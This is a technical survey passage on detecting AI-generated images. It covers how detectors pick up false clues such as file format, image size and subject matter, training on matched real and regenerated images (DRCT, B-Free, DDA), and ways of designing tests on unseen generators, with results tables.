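Ricker and colleagues then tested the official checkpoints of six detectors: UnivFD, RINE, SPAI, DRCT, AIDE and B-Free. DRCT was trained partly on photographs reconstructed by diffusion models. AIDE combines CLIP features with patches chosen for their high or low frequencies. B-Free, from *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), was trained on closely matched real and generated images. The researchers applied six transformations to the images: JPEG compression, WebP compression, enlarging, shrinking, rotation and conversion to greyscale. The table shows the JPEG results on 1,000 photographs that had never been compressed and on images generated from descriptions of those photographs.

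| Detector | Real images | Generated images | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE behaved much like detector (b). Compression lowered its scores for photographs by an average of 0.547. Since no score can fall below 0, their average before compression must have been at least 0.547, so AIDE tended to classify uncompressed photographs as generated. Compression moved many of them to the correct side of the threshold, and AIDE's accuracy and AUC both rose on average on this data, even though its scores moved strongly toward "real". On a second collection of photographs and generated images, compression lowered AIDE's AUC from 81% to less than 70%.

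Ricker and colleagues also describe SPAI as drifting toward "real" under JPEG compression. The generated images did shift that way, but the photographs shifted slightly toward "generated". Mismatched training data is not the only possible cause. A detector that labels an image real whenever it finds no marks of generation would also label generated images real once compression erased those marks. Its results for photographs would not change, and ATS would rise without any format shortcut. The evidence that AIDE relies on such a shortcut is stronger because both classes shifted in the same direction.

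All six detectors were biased under at least one transformation. UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI tended to give enlarged images higher scores, and AIDE's scores changed erratically with size. B-Free was stable under moderate compression but not under resizing. On the second collection, its mean score for generated images was 0.50 at the original size, 0.81 when Ricker and colleagues doubled the size, and 0.17 when they halved it. Converting generated images to greyscale lowered SPAI's mean score for them from 0.87 to almost 0, possibly because it had learned to associate missing colour with real greyscale pictures such as old photographs.

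Rotation affected all six detectors, and it shifted the scores of photographs slightly more than those of generated images. Lorch and Böhme attribute the effect to a directional trace in generated images, but this cannot explain the shift in photographs' scores. The detectors' unfamiliarity with rotated images may explain it, since few developers rotate their training images. ATS cannot measure bias toward subject matter, because there is no simple way to change what a picture shows without changing anything else.

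### When a false clue helps or hurts transfer

A false clue raises the measured transfer if the unseen generator's test images share it, and lowers it if they don't. In GenImage, a detector that relies on file format scores higher on every unseen generator. One that relies on the 512-pixel size of Stable Diffusion's images also scores higher on Wukong, whose images are the same size. But it may miss images from GLIDE and BigGAN, which are other sizes, even if it could have learned to recognise their traces of generation. This would explain why Grommelt and colleagues' matched training lowered accuracy on Wukong while raising the average.

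A format clue can also distort the measured effect of compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* found that strong JPEG compression seemed to improve one reconstruction score on GenImage, raising its AUC by 2.2 points. Re-encoding all the images at the same quality reduced the gain to 1.1 points. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from BigGAN, whose small images had to be enlarged, so correcting for format had not removed a difference in size.

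Photographs and generated images on social media have usually both been compressed, so a detector that treats a lack of compression as a sign of a fake will tend to miss the generated ones. Cavia and colleagues tested six ProGAN-trained detectors on images from Reddit, X and Facebook, and the detectors' mean accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 68.3%. The loss of format clues probably contributed to these results, but the images also came from newer generators and showed different subjects.

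*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports the same problem in its own data. Its first test collection contained FFHQ portraits and StyleGAN faces. All the real images used one JPEG quantization table and all the generated ones used another, so the two could be separated by file header alone. One detector reached an AUC of 99.61% on this collection. The second collection consisted of screenshots that had all been rescaled and recompressed in the same way, and detection failed. The paper concludes that either poor transfer or compression could explain the failure.

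## Training on matched pairs and on many generators

Developers can keep a detector from learning to separate real images from fakes by file format, image size or subject matter if they remove those differences from its training data. The AutoGAN simulator did this in 2019 by rebuilding photographs, so that each fake showed the same scene as a real image. Several newer methods rebuild photographs with parts of diffusion models. Developers can also train a detector on images from many more generators, so that recognising one generator's trace is no longer enough.

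### Photographs rebuilt by a diffusion model

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *DRCT*, reasoned that if a classifier can recognise fakes that closely resemble photographs, other fakes should be easier for it to recognise. To make such fakes, they encoded a photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise to the code, removed the noise, and decoded the result.

DRCT trains on photographs, copies of those photographs, ordinary Stable Diffusion images, and copies of those images. Only the original photographs have the label "real". In addition to the usual loss, training uses a contrastive loss that compares two images by the distance $D$ between their features:

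$$L_{\text{con}}=Y\,D^2+(1-Y)\,\max(0,\,1-D)^2.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if both images have the same label and 0 if they don't. Two photographs at a distance of 0.2 add 0.04 to the loss, while a photograph and a fake at that distance add 0.64. The penalty is therefore largest for fakes whose features are close to a photograph's.

When UnivFD, the detector built on frozen CLIP features, was trained with DRCT on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, its mean accuracy rose from 79.45% to 89.49%. The gain came from the generators least like Stable Diffusion, such as ADM (58.07% to 79.42%) and BigGAN (57.72% to 81.67%). DRCT also raised the mean accuracy of a modern CNN from 74.98% to 82.08%, but the CNN's accuracy on BigGAN was still only 58.81%.

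A separate experiment with the CNN shows which parts of the method helped. Training on COCO photographs and ordinary Stable Diffusion images gave 68.98% accuracy on GenImage. Replacing those fakes with copies of the photographs raised accuracy to 73.53%, and using all the kinds of fake together raised it to 76.99%. Adding the contrastive loss then produced the largest gain, to 83.53%.

The copies match the photographs in subject and composition, though denoising alters small details. The ordinary Stable Diffusion images have no matching photographs, so a detector trained on them can still learn differences in subject or style.

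### Photographs passed through the autoencoder

Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, left out the noise and denoising. They made their fakes by passing photographs once through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder, as in AEROBLADE. But they used the autoencoder only to prepare training data, so the finished detector runs without it. Fully generated images pass through the same decoder, so the detector should recognise them too.

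The detectors trained on autoencoder copies used the same photographs, network and training recipe as Corvi and colleagues' latent diffusion detector, so they differ from it mainly in their fakes. Corvi and colleagues' fakes were all 256 pixels wide, while many of the photographs were larger. Training cropped each image at random and resized the crop to 256 pixels, which always enlarged the fakes but shrank many of the photographs. The Corvi detector learned to associate shrinking with real images, and its scores for Stable Diffusion images fell sharply when those images were shrunk. The other detectors' scores fell much more gradually.

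In a second version, each photograph and its copy appear in the same training batch with the same crop. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector labelled correctly after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes.

| Test images | Ordinary fakes | Autoencoder copies | Copies in the same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 98.40 | 99.85 | 99.50 |
| Stable Diffusion | 77.78 | 86.50 | 88.06 |
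| Midjourney | 50.45 | 70.68 | 72.36 |
| Kandinsky | 59.23 | 64.88 | 68.60 |
| Playground | 24.27 | 61.25 | 76.36 |

The gain was largest on Playground, which has an autoencoder similar to the one used in training but a much larger denoising network. Corvi and colleagues' fakes also contained traces of one denoising network, and Sundara Rajan and colleagues suspect that the detector trained on those fakes came to depend on these traces.

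Matched pairs also reduced the amount of training data needed. Trained on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 copies, the detector caught 83.37% of generated images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 46.51% when trained on the same number of ordinary fakes. The researchers also replaced the photographs with abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs. A detector trained on these pictures and their copies recognised nearly all unaltered fakes, but it labelled only about 84% of real images correctly. A network can therefore learn the decoder's trace without seeing a photograph, but with more false alarms.

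The pairs match in content, size and shape, but the autoencoder may remove some compression artifacts, such as those from WebP, so their presence can still identify the real images.

### One autoencoder's trace

The main objection to this method is that the detector may learn to recognize the traces of one autoencoder and little else. Sundara Rajan and colleagues' best version caught 25.87% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose autoencoder is very different from the one they trained on. The detector trained on ordinary fakes did worse, catching 3.18%.

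Duan's classifiers, each trained on copies from a single autoencoder, also tended to label images from other generators as real, even though their training images were matched. The one trained with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder caught 97.3% of Stable Diffusion images, 35.3% of FLUX images and 16.8% of SDXL images. The one trained with FLUX's autoencoder caught 98.3% of FLUX images but only 0.1% of SDXL images, while labelling at least 99% of real images correctly.

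Duan also showed that a later processing step can easily undo the matching. One classifier was trained on JPEG-compressed photographs and on copies made before that compression. It labelled 83.1% of compressed photographs as real, but only 26.6% of uncompressed ones.

### Regenerated scenes with replaced objects

B-Free adds diffusion steps and deliberate changes to the content. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues describe making about 309,000 fakes from 51,517 COCO photographs. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 designed for inpainting, or replacing a selected part of a picture. With nothing selected, the model regenerates the whole scene with the same content. In other fakes, it replaces one object with another, such as a dog with a different dog or a cat. In some versions, the researchers also restored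 the original pixels around the object, so much of the fake is a real photograph.

They then fine-tuned all of DINOv2 on large crops, without resizing the images. The table compares results for different kinds of training fakes, averaged over seven generators and images from three social networks.

| Fakes used in training | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5 | 61.9 |
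| Autoencoder copies | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Diffusion copies | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Diffusion copies, objects replaced within a category | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| The same, plus objects from other categories | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| The same, plus scaling, noise and other changes | 99.3 | 96.4 |

Training on near-copies of the photographs, instead of fakes that matched them only in subject, raised accuracy by about 19 points but AUC by only about one. The detector trained on subject-matched fakes already ranked unseen generators' images well, but it mislabelled many of them at the normal threshold. Training on near-copies may place the network's boundary close to the photographs, so that images with weaker traces of generation still fall on the generated side. Replacing objects improved the ranking as well.

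Training RINE, a different network, on B-Free's images instead of ProGAN images also raised its accuracy on the same tests from 65.0% to 83.2%. Guillaro and colleagues chose their augmentations using the same test collections on which they compared B-Free with other detectors, so the 96.4% may be slightly too high. On three other collections, B-Free averaged 90.4%.

The regenerated scenes match the photographs in content and size. But neither B-Free nor the autoencoder method matches their compression, as Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on a future generator that makes images in a completely different way.

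### Matching the fine detail

Dual Data Alignment (DDA) addresses a remaining difference between photographs and their autoencoder copies. JPEG compression removes much of a photograph's finest detail, and the decoder replaces it with new detail. The copy can then have more high-frequency content than the original, and a detector may learn to treat that content as a sign of generation. Rajan and Lee had suggested the opposite, that crisp detail makes a detector label an image real. Both can happen, because a decoder can blur lettering and still add faint noise at frequencies that JPEG compression removed.

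DDA makes each fake in three steps:

1. Pass the photograph through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder.
2. Split the photograph and the copy into wave patterns, and replace the copy's fine patterns with the photograph's.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, using a random proportion for each image.

In the best setting, the second step replaces every pattern in the upper half of the frequency range, horizontally or vertically. Only patterns in the lower half in both directions still come from the copy. These make up a half times a half, or a quarter, of the total. The last step computes

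$$x_{\text{mix}}=r\,x_{\text{real}}+(1-r)\,x_{\text{syn}}.$$

If a pixel is 120 in the photograph and 128 in the altered copy, a proportion of $r=0.25$ gives 126. This brings the fake even closer to the photograph, but the autoencoder's remaining trace is mostly in the coarser patterns.

Chen, Xi and colleagues trained DINOv2 with LoRA on about 11,800 photographs and the same number of fakes. The table compares mean accuracy for plain autoencoder copies and for DDA, with the same network and training settings. The researchers compressed GenImage's generated images to match its photographs, so that detectors could not rely on the usual difference in file format.

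| Test images | Autoencoder copies | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, ADM | 82.7 | 94.3 |
| GenImage, GLIDE | 74.7 | 93.1 |
| GenImage, BigGAN | 89.4 | 95.8 |
| GenImage, all eight generators | 86.2 | 95.5 |
| Synthbuster, nine generators | 85.2 | 94.6 |
| Chameleon | 62.8 | 74.3 |

DDA also raised the detection rate on FLUX images from 64.0% to 87.0%. Its accuracy was lower on Chameleon, probably because the images there are heavily processed.

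Chen, Xi and colleagues ran SAFE, a frequency-based detector, on plain autoencoder copies to show that detectors use the extra detail. SAFE caught 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small part of the highest frequencies. The drop could also mean that they had erased real evidence of generation.

The Synthbuster results are stronger evidence. Before DDA, accuracy was between 85.8% and 86.3% for every generator except GLIDE. All these tests use the same real photographs, so such uniform scores suggest that the detector caught nearly all the fakes and mislabelled about 28% of the photographs. Those photographs had never been compressed, so they kept the full detail that a detector would mistake for a sign of generation. With DDA, accuracy rose to about 95.4%, which corresponds to false alarms on about 9% of the photographs.

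These results also partly answer the objection about one autoencoder. ADM and BigGAN have no such autoencoder, yet the detector recognised their images after training only on Stable Diffusion's. Even when trained on plain copies, it scored 89.4% on BigGAN, whereas Sundara Rajan and colleagues' ResNet-50 detector scored 50.6% in the same test. The pretrained network seems to affect how well a detector transfers to other generators.

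But DINOv2 alone is not enough. When Guillaro and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 on autoencoder copies, it scored 52.2% on DALL-E 2, compared with 86.0% for Chen, Xi and colleagues' plain-copy version. The latter used LoRA, which changes the network less and may have preserved more of its general features, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Grouping generators by their last component

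If the trace comes from the last part of a generator, the type of that part may matter more than the generator family. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, sorted 21 generators by the component that produces the pixels:

- A **VAE decoder** turns a compressed code made of continuous numbers into an image. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and HiDream.
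- A **VQ de-tokenizer** turns entries from a fixed list into an image, as in Emu3, LlamaGen and Janus-Pro.
- A **diffusion denoiser** removes noise to produce the final pixels, as in GLIDE, DALL-E 3 and PixelFlow.
- A **single-stage generator** makes the image directly, as in GigaGAN.

This grouping does not follow model families. MAR predicts parts of an image autoregressively but ends with a denoiser, so it belongs with the diffusion denoisers. Liu and colleagues class DeepFloyd IF with the VAE decoders because its last stage is a Stable Diffusion upscaler. That could explain why AEROBLADE did well on DeepFloyd IF in Yao and colleagues' test.

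Liu and colleagues made their fakes by passing COCO photographs through one component from each of the first three groups: Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder, Janus-Pro's tokenizer and de-tokenizer, and PixelFlow's denoiser. They added noise to the photographs before passing them through the denoiser. The copies match the photographs in content but can still have a different compression history. They then fine-tuned a separate DINOv3 detector on each set of copies.

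They also trained a detector on only 300 fakes and 300 photographs. They used a clustering method to pick 100 copies from each component so that most of the other copies had features similar to those of at least one picked copy. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

| Test generator | Last component | Trained on decoder | Trained on de-tokenizer | Trained on denoiser | Trained on 300 fakes |
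|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | denoiser | 98.85 | 98.75 | 98.60 | 98.05 |
| DALL-E 3 | denoiser | 99.70 | 99.85 | 99.85 | 99.15 |
| LlamaGen | de-tokenizer | 99.70 | 99.85 | 99.90 | 99.15 |
| FLUX | decoder | 99.17 | 99.19 | 99.89 | 98.95 |
| HiDream | decoder | 99.15 | 97.15 | 88.95 | 96.80 |

The detector trained on 300 fakes averaged 98.83% over 22 test sets, including images from social networks and satellite pictures made by a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2. B-Free scored 81.40% on HiDream and 69.62% on FLUX in the same tests.

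It hardly mattered which component had supplied the training fakes, except on HiDream images. There, a detector trained on copies from HiDream's own last component reached only 90.5%, while one trained on copies from Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder reached 99.15%. The results therefore support training on copies, but not the idea that a detector needs fakes from the right group. The components may leave some of the same traces, or DINOv3 may already separate generated images from real ones so well that almost any matched fakes are enough. Liu and colleagues did not compare their detector with a DINOv3 detector trained on ordinary fakes, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

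The FLUX result also needs some caution because the researchers used a different collection of photographs for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 than for the other rows. NPR and AIDE, which both react strongly to compression, scored between 88% and 98.5% on these two generators, but no more than about 63% on the others in the comparison. File format or another difference between the collections may have made those two tests easier. None of the 22 test sets was specifically for single-stage generators, so transfer to that group remains largely untested.

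### More generators in the training set

*Community Forensics* (2024) pairs 2.7 million images from thousands of generators with 2.7 million real ones. The idea is that a network trained on so many generators should do better by learning traces that many of them share than by learning those of any single one. The detector is a small vision transformer with CLIP-style pretraining. Ojha and colleagues froze CLIP, but *Community Forensics* trains every layer, which should be less risky when no single generator dominates the data.

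The OpenFake dataset focuses on recent generators. According to Goria and Negri, it has about 4 million images, including some from commercial generators such as GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 and Flux 1.1 Pro, but none from GANs. OpenFake's developers trained a vision transformer on the dataset and tested it on images from social media, where it reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.08 for a detector trained on GenImage. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged images that are fake, and a perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.08 usually means the detector caught only about 4% of the fakes.

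This difference is probably due in part to more recent training data. GenImage's format clue may also contribute, since it would mislead a detector on compressed social media images.

Adding sources to the training data does not by itself remove such false clues. Duan trained a classifier on the varied web images in the Chameleon dataset. The classifier detected 85.4% of AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai, but labelled only 24.9% of human artists' pictures as real. It may have learned to associate an illustrated style with AI generation.

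Guillaro and colleagues compared variety and matching more directly by training one version of a detector on D³, which has 9.2 million fakes from four generators, and another on B-Free's matched fakes, all made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both versions had a mean AUC of 99.0%, but accuracy was 87.5% with D³ and 95.2% with the matched fakes. On FLUX, the D³ version ranked images slightly better, but its accuracy was only 63.1%, compared with 85.3% for the B-Free version. Because D³ covers four generators rather than thousands, this comparison provides little evidence about the largest datasets. It does suggest that matching can improve the threshold even when variety has already produced a good ranking.

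### Updating a detector for new generators

Even a very large collection goes out of date as new generators appear. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that a network trained on particular generators memorises traces that soon become obsolete. To keep up, OpenFake's developers continue to add generators to their collection, but a detector benefits only when someone retrains it.

Developers can retrain a detector as new generators are released. Chen, Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 detector by Epstein and colleagues that learned from each new generator in turn. Matched pairs could make such updates easier, because if a new generator's autoencoder is public, developers can produce training fakes from photographs they already have. Chen, Xi and colleagues measured about 0.18 seconds per image for this step. The good results with 1,000 pairs, and with 300 selected fakes, suggest that an update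 may not need many images.

Closed generators are harder to cover because their last component is not available, so developers have to collect labelled output. Cozzolino and colleagues' experiments with small training sets showed that a detector's ranking can improve while its threshold gets worse. An operator would therefore need to set aside some of the new examples to check the threshold. Until those examples exist, the detector has to rely on what it learned from older generators.

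## How cross-generator tests are designed

Researchers cannot test a detector on generators that do not exist yet, so they withhold some existing generators from training and treat those as new. They can do this in several ways, depending on the question they want to answer.

| Design | Trained on | Tested on | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to many | One generator | Many others | How far does one generator's trace carry over? |
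| Full matrix | Each generator in turn | Every generator | Which generators transfer to which? |
| Leave-out | All but a few generators, or all but one family | Those left out | Does variety in training prepare a detector for something new? |
| Release order | Generators up to a certain date | Later ones | Would the detector have recognised the next releases? |
| Official checkpoints | Whatever the developers used | A new collection | What does someone who downloads the detector get? |
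| Shared retraining | The same images for every method | The rest of that collection | Which method learns most from the same data? |
| Web collection | Any of the above | Images found online | Does the detector work on pictures that people post? |

### From one generator to many

Wang and colleagues trained their detector on images from only one generator, ProGAN, because developers cannot know how many new generators a detector will be used on, or how varied they will be. They tested each generator against its own set of matching real images and calculated average precision (AP) separately for each one, because they expected AP to depend on what the images show.

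The choice of training generator affects the result, as the earlier comparison with StyleGAN2 showed. When Wang and colleagues trained their detector on BigGAN images, mean AP on the ten remaining generators was about 82, compared with about 90 after training on ProGAN images. They suggest that ProGAN did better because its images came from 20 separately trained models, while all the BigGAN images came from a single model.

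### The GenImage matrix

A full matrix repeats the one-to-many test with the detector trained on each generator in turn. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection built for this purpose. Each of eight generators made 162 training images and 6 test images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories (slightly more for Stable Diffusion (SD) 1.5). Each generator's part of the collection has its own photographs, with none shared between parts. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, with one row per training generator and one column per test generator.

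| Trained on | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | Wukong | Midjourney | VQDM | GLIDE | ADM | BigGAN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 54.9 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 72.1 |
| SD 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 54.4 | 56.9 | 60.1 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 71.7 |
| Wukong | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| Midjourney | 76.4 | 76.9 | 71.4 | 98.8 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 64.1 | 50.1 | 71.1 |
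| VQDM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 99.9 | 60.1 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| GLIDE | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 99.9 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 60.2 |
| ADM | 53.1 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 88.3 | 70.4 |
| BigGAN | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 68.4 | 50.6 | 99.9 | 58.6 |

Transfer between two generators can work well in one direction and badly in the other. A classifier trained on ADM reached 97.1% on GLIDE, but one trained on GLIDE reached only 56.0% on ADM. A one-to-many test, which trains on a single generator and tests on several, would measure only one of these directions.

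The mean of all 64 results is 66.9%, but eight of them come from testing a classifier on the same generator it was trained on. Without those eight, the mean is 62.3%. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong are so alike that a classifier trained on any one of them recognises images from the other two almost perfectly. If the six results that pair these generators with one another are also excluded, the mean drops to 57.8%.

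Because a full matrix takes eight training runs per method, many researchers train only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and average the results over all eight test sets. Zhu and colleagues also proposed this shorter version, and they chose that generator because its row in the matrix had the highest mean. That mean is high largely because three of the eight test sets come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or closely related generators. On the other five, the same ResNet-50 averages 55.8%.

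Including closely related generators in the average can reverse a ranking. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results for many methods under the shorter version. Swin-T, an ordinary vision transformer, averages 74.8% across all the generators, and UnivFD, which uses frozen CLIP features, averages 73.3%. But on the five less closely related generators, Swin-T averages 59.9% and UnivFD 68.5%. GenImage's differences in file format and image size also affect every cell of the matrix.

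A generator can count as unseen even when the detector's developers know a lot about it. Pandey's detector, Déjà VAE, uses no generated images in training, so all eight GenImage generators count as unseen. But it uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and Pandey points out that the detector's advantage on GenImage is largest for generators that decode their images with that autoencoder. For those generators, the test measures transfer to new images from a known decoder.

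### Leaving generators out

Most developers train on as many generators as they can, so a leave-out test, which withholds some generators from training and tests on them, is closer to normal practice. *UniGADD* (2026) withheld between 3 and 13 generators and repeated each test with ten random selections. Its new detector averaged 92.47% accuracy on generators it had seen and 83.63% on unseen ones. Going from 3 withheld generators to 13 lowered its accuracy on unseen generators by 15.09 points, while Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector lost 30.86 points. Withholding 13 generators also removed nearly 80% of the training data, so part of the loss may come from having fewer training images.

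Choosing the withheld generators at random usually leaves a relative of a withheld generator in the training set. Suppose a researcher withholds three of GenImage's eight generators at random, and one of them is Stable Diffusion 1.4. The other two can be any of 21 pairs, only one of which consists of both its near-copies, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. In the other 20 cases, the detector trains on at least one near-copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though that generator counts as "unseen" in the test.

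Leaving out a whole family of generators is a stricter test, although latent diffusion models and autoregressive models can end in similar decoders. Changing only the family is also hard. Willi and colleagues trained on a collection of mostly GAN images and tested on diffusion images, but they note that the real photographs changed too. They also trained detectors on one diffusion dataset and tested them on another. Because the two datasets share many generators, they treat this mainly as a test of how well a detector works on new photographs, prompts and processing.

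### Following the order of release

A leave-out test may train a detector on generators from 2024 and test it on one from 2019, which does not show how the detector would handle future releases. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) criticises ordinary tests on unseen generators for this reason and argues for training on older generators and testing on newer ones.

In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) ordered 14 generators by release date, from June 2020 to March 2023. They added the generators one at a time to the training data of a ResNet-50 detector and tested it on all 14 after each step. As the training set grew, the detector got better at detecting images from generators not yet added. For most generators, its AUC was already at least 98% just before they were added.

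Accuracy was less dependable. Before training on GLIDE, the classifier scored every GLIDE image higher than every photograph, but labelled only 15% of the GLIDE images as generated. Accuracy on Adobe Firefly, the last generator in the sequence, was still fairly low after the classifier had trained on the other 13.

The 98% figure is partly due to how similar successive releases were. About half of the later generators were new versions or descendants of earlier ones, such as Midjourney 3, 4 and 5. A generator released after a company switched to a new design would be a harder test.

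The sources of the images could also have helped the classifier. All the real images came from LAION's web collection, but two of the early generators were trained on LSUN, a set of photographs of particular scenes and objects. Epstein and colleagues collected DALL-E 2 images from Reddit and Midjourney images from Discord. They cropped the bottom 16 pixels from the DALL-E 2 images to remove a visible watermark, but less obvious traces of a website's processing may have remained. If Discord left such traces on images from one version of Midjourney, it probably left them on images from the next version too.

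*AI-GenBench* (2025) extends the method to 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024, with 5,000 images from each. Its photographs come from four collections and its generated images from 12 existing datasets, and images from a single generator often come from several of those datasets. This mix should reduce the effect of any one source's quirks. The benchmark also sets a standard training procedure, which makes results from different research groups easier to compare.

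A detector may score lower on a later test set because of the new generators or because of something else about that set. *REALIS* (2026) addresses this by putting five generators in the training, validation and test sets, so researchers can compare seen and unseen generators within the same test. Two other test generators appear in the validation set, which developers use to choose settings, so those two are not entirely new. A separate, harder set combines recent open models with all the proprietary ones. A low score there could come from the newer designs or from the hidden processing in commercial products.

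### Official checkpoints and shared retraining

People who need a detector usually download one and use it unchanged. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 released versions of 16 detectors this way on 12 datasets, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

Each checkpoint in this design has its own training data, which can overlap with the test data. GenImage was the easiest of the 12 datasets, with a mean accuracy of 80.0%, and Ren and colleagues think this is because many of the detectors had trained on overlapping data. One version of AIDE scored 99.7% on GenImage, but it had trained on GenImage, so that score does not measure transfer. This kind of test also cannot show whether one detector beats another because of its design or its training data.

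Retraining all the methods on the same images removes that difference, but how researchers split the images still matters. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 5% of its images for training and 95% for testing. Images with the same prompt stay on the same side of the split, so detectors cannot score well by remembering scenes. But the training set includes images from all 26 generators, with about 250 from most of them. The main test therefore measures how well a method learns these generators from a few examples of each. To test transfer, Ding and colleagues ran the retrained detectors on two other collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37.

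Those collections also contain different photographs. LTD, a detector that tracks how features change between the layers of a vision model, scored 87.1% on AIGI-26 but 51.9% on DailyBench. The separate results for each class suggest that the drop has a cause other than new generators.

| LTD, trained on AIGI-26 | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGI-26 | 76.4 | 97.8 | 87.1 |
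| DailyBench | 9.9 | 94.0 | 51.9 |

LTD caught nearly as many generated images as before but mislabelled nine in ten photographs as generated. New generators cannot directly cause errors on photographs, so most of the drop in performance must come from the change in real images or in how they were processed.

Retraining can also disadvantage a detector that worked partly because of its original training recipe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested several detectors both as released and after retraining on a common dataset. Retraining lowered SPAI's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.3 from 84.8% to 60.6% but raised it on Stable Diffusion 3 from 53.6% to 69.7%, so testing only one version would have given an unfair picture of SPAI.

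### Images collected from the web

The collections described so far mostly contain images that researchers generated themselves, often from short prompts. Yan, Li and colleagues thought these were too easy to detect, because people who share AI images online often spend a long time adjusting them. To build Chameleon, they collected more than 150,000 AI-generated pictures from the sharing sites ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, and more than 20,000 photographs from sites such as Unsplash, using the same search words for both.

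"A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection" introduces a test set called Chameleon. Small images, duplicates and unsafe content were removed, and 20 annotators then judged whether a camera could have taken each generated picture. Two annotators judged each picture independently, and it was kept only if both thought it was real. The final test set has 11,170 generated images and 14,863 photographs.

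The test set contains more real items than generated ones, so a program that labels everything real would score 57.1%. Most of the detectors in the original tests scored close to that figure, and overall accuracy could rank a less useful detector above a more useful one. The table shows two detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Detector | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
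| NPR | 100 | 2.43 | 58.13 |
| UnivFD | 41.09 | 74.97 | 55.62 |

NPR scored higher but missed almost every generated image. UnivFD caught three quarters of them, at the cost of flagging most of the photographs.

Chameleon's generated images and photographs also differ in subject. People are the main subject of 53% of the generated images but only 25% of the photographs. Animals are the main subject of 3% of the generated images and 27% of the photographs. A rule that labels every picture of a person as generated and everything else as real would be right 65.4% of the time, nearly as often as the best detector in the original tests (65.8%). Those detectors had no opportunity to learn this rule because they had not trained on Chameleon, but a detector trained or tuned on it would.

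Researchers also cannot be sure that a detector is facing an unseen generator when they test it on Chameleon, because the source websites do not reliably record which generator made each image. Many of the images come from Midjourney, DALL-E 3 or customised versions of Stable Diffusion, so a detector trained on Stable Diffusion may have already seen images from a similar generator. Chameleon also kept only the generated images that annotators mistook for real, so a detector's success rate on it does not estimate the rate for AI images on the web in general.

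Real photographs on the web also change over time as cameras and upload processing develop. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) allows for this by matching 10,866 AI-generated web images from 2023 to 2025 with an equal number of authentic images from the same years. If a detector catches a smaller share of the generated images each year while its false-alarm rate stays level, changes in the photographs are probably not the cause. Year-to-year differences in the generated images' subjects or compression could still explain the drop.

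### Choosing the threshold

Cozzolino and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in all their tests because a real user has no labelled images from an unknown generator to set a better one. Thakur and colleagues chose a threshold on validation images from the training generators and kept it for the unseen generator. Either choice is realistic as long as it doesn't use the new generator's images.

A few labelled examples from the new generator do not always help. Wang and colleagues' two-image adjustment helped on face-swapped frames but gave mixed results on other generators. The table compares the adjusted threshold with the original and with the best possible threshold, which they found using the whole test set.

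| Test images | Threshold from training | Threshold from two images | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 87.1 | 91.9 | 96.8 |
| BigGAN | 70.2 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| CycleGAN | 85.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| StarGAN | 91.7 | 86.0 | 92.8 |

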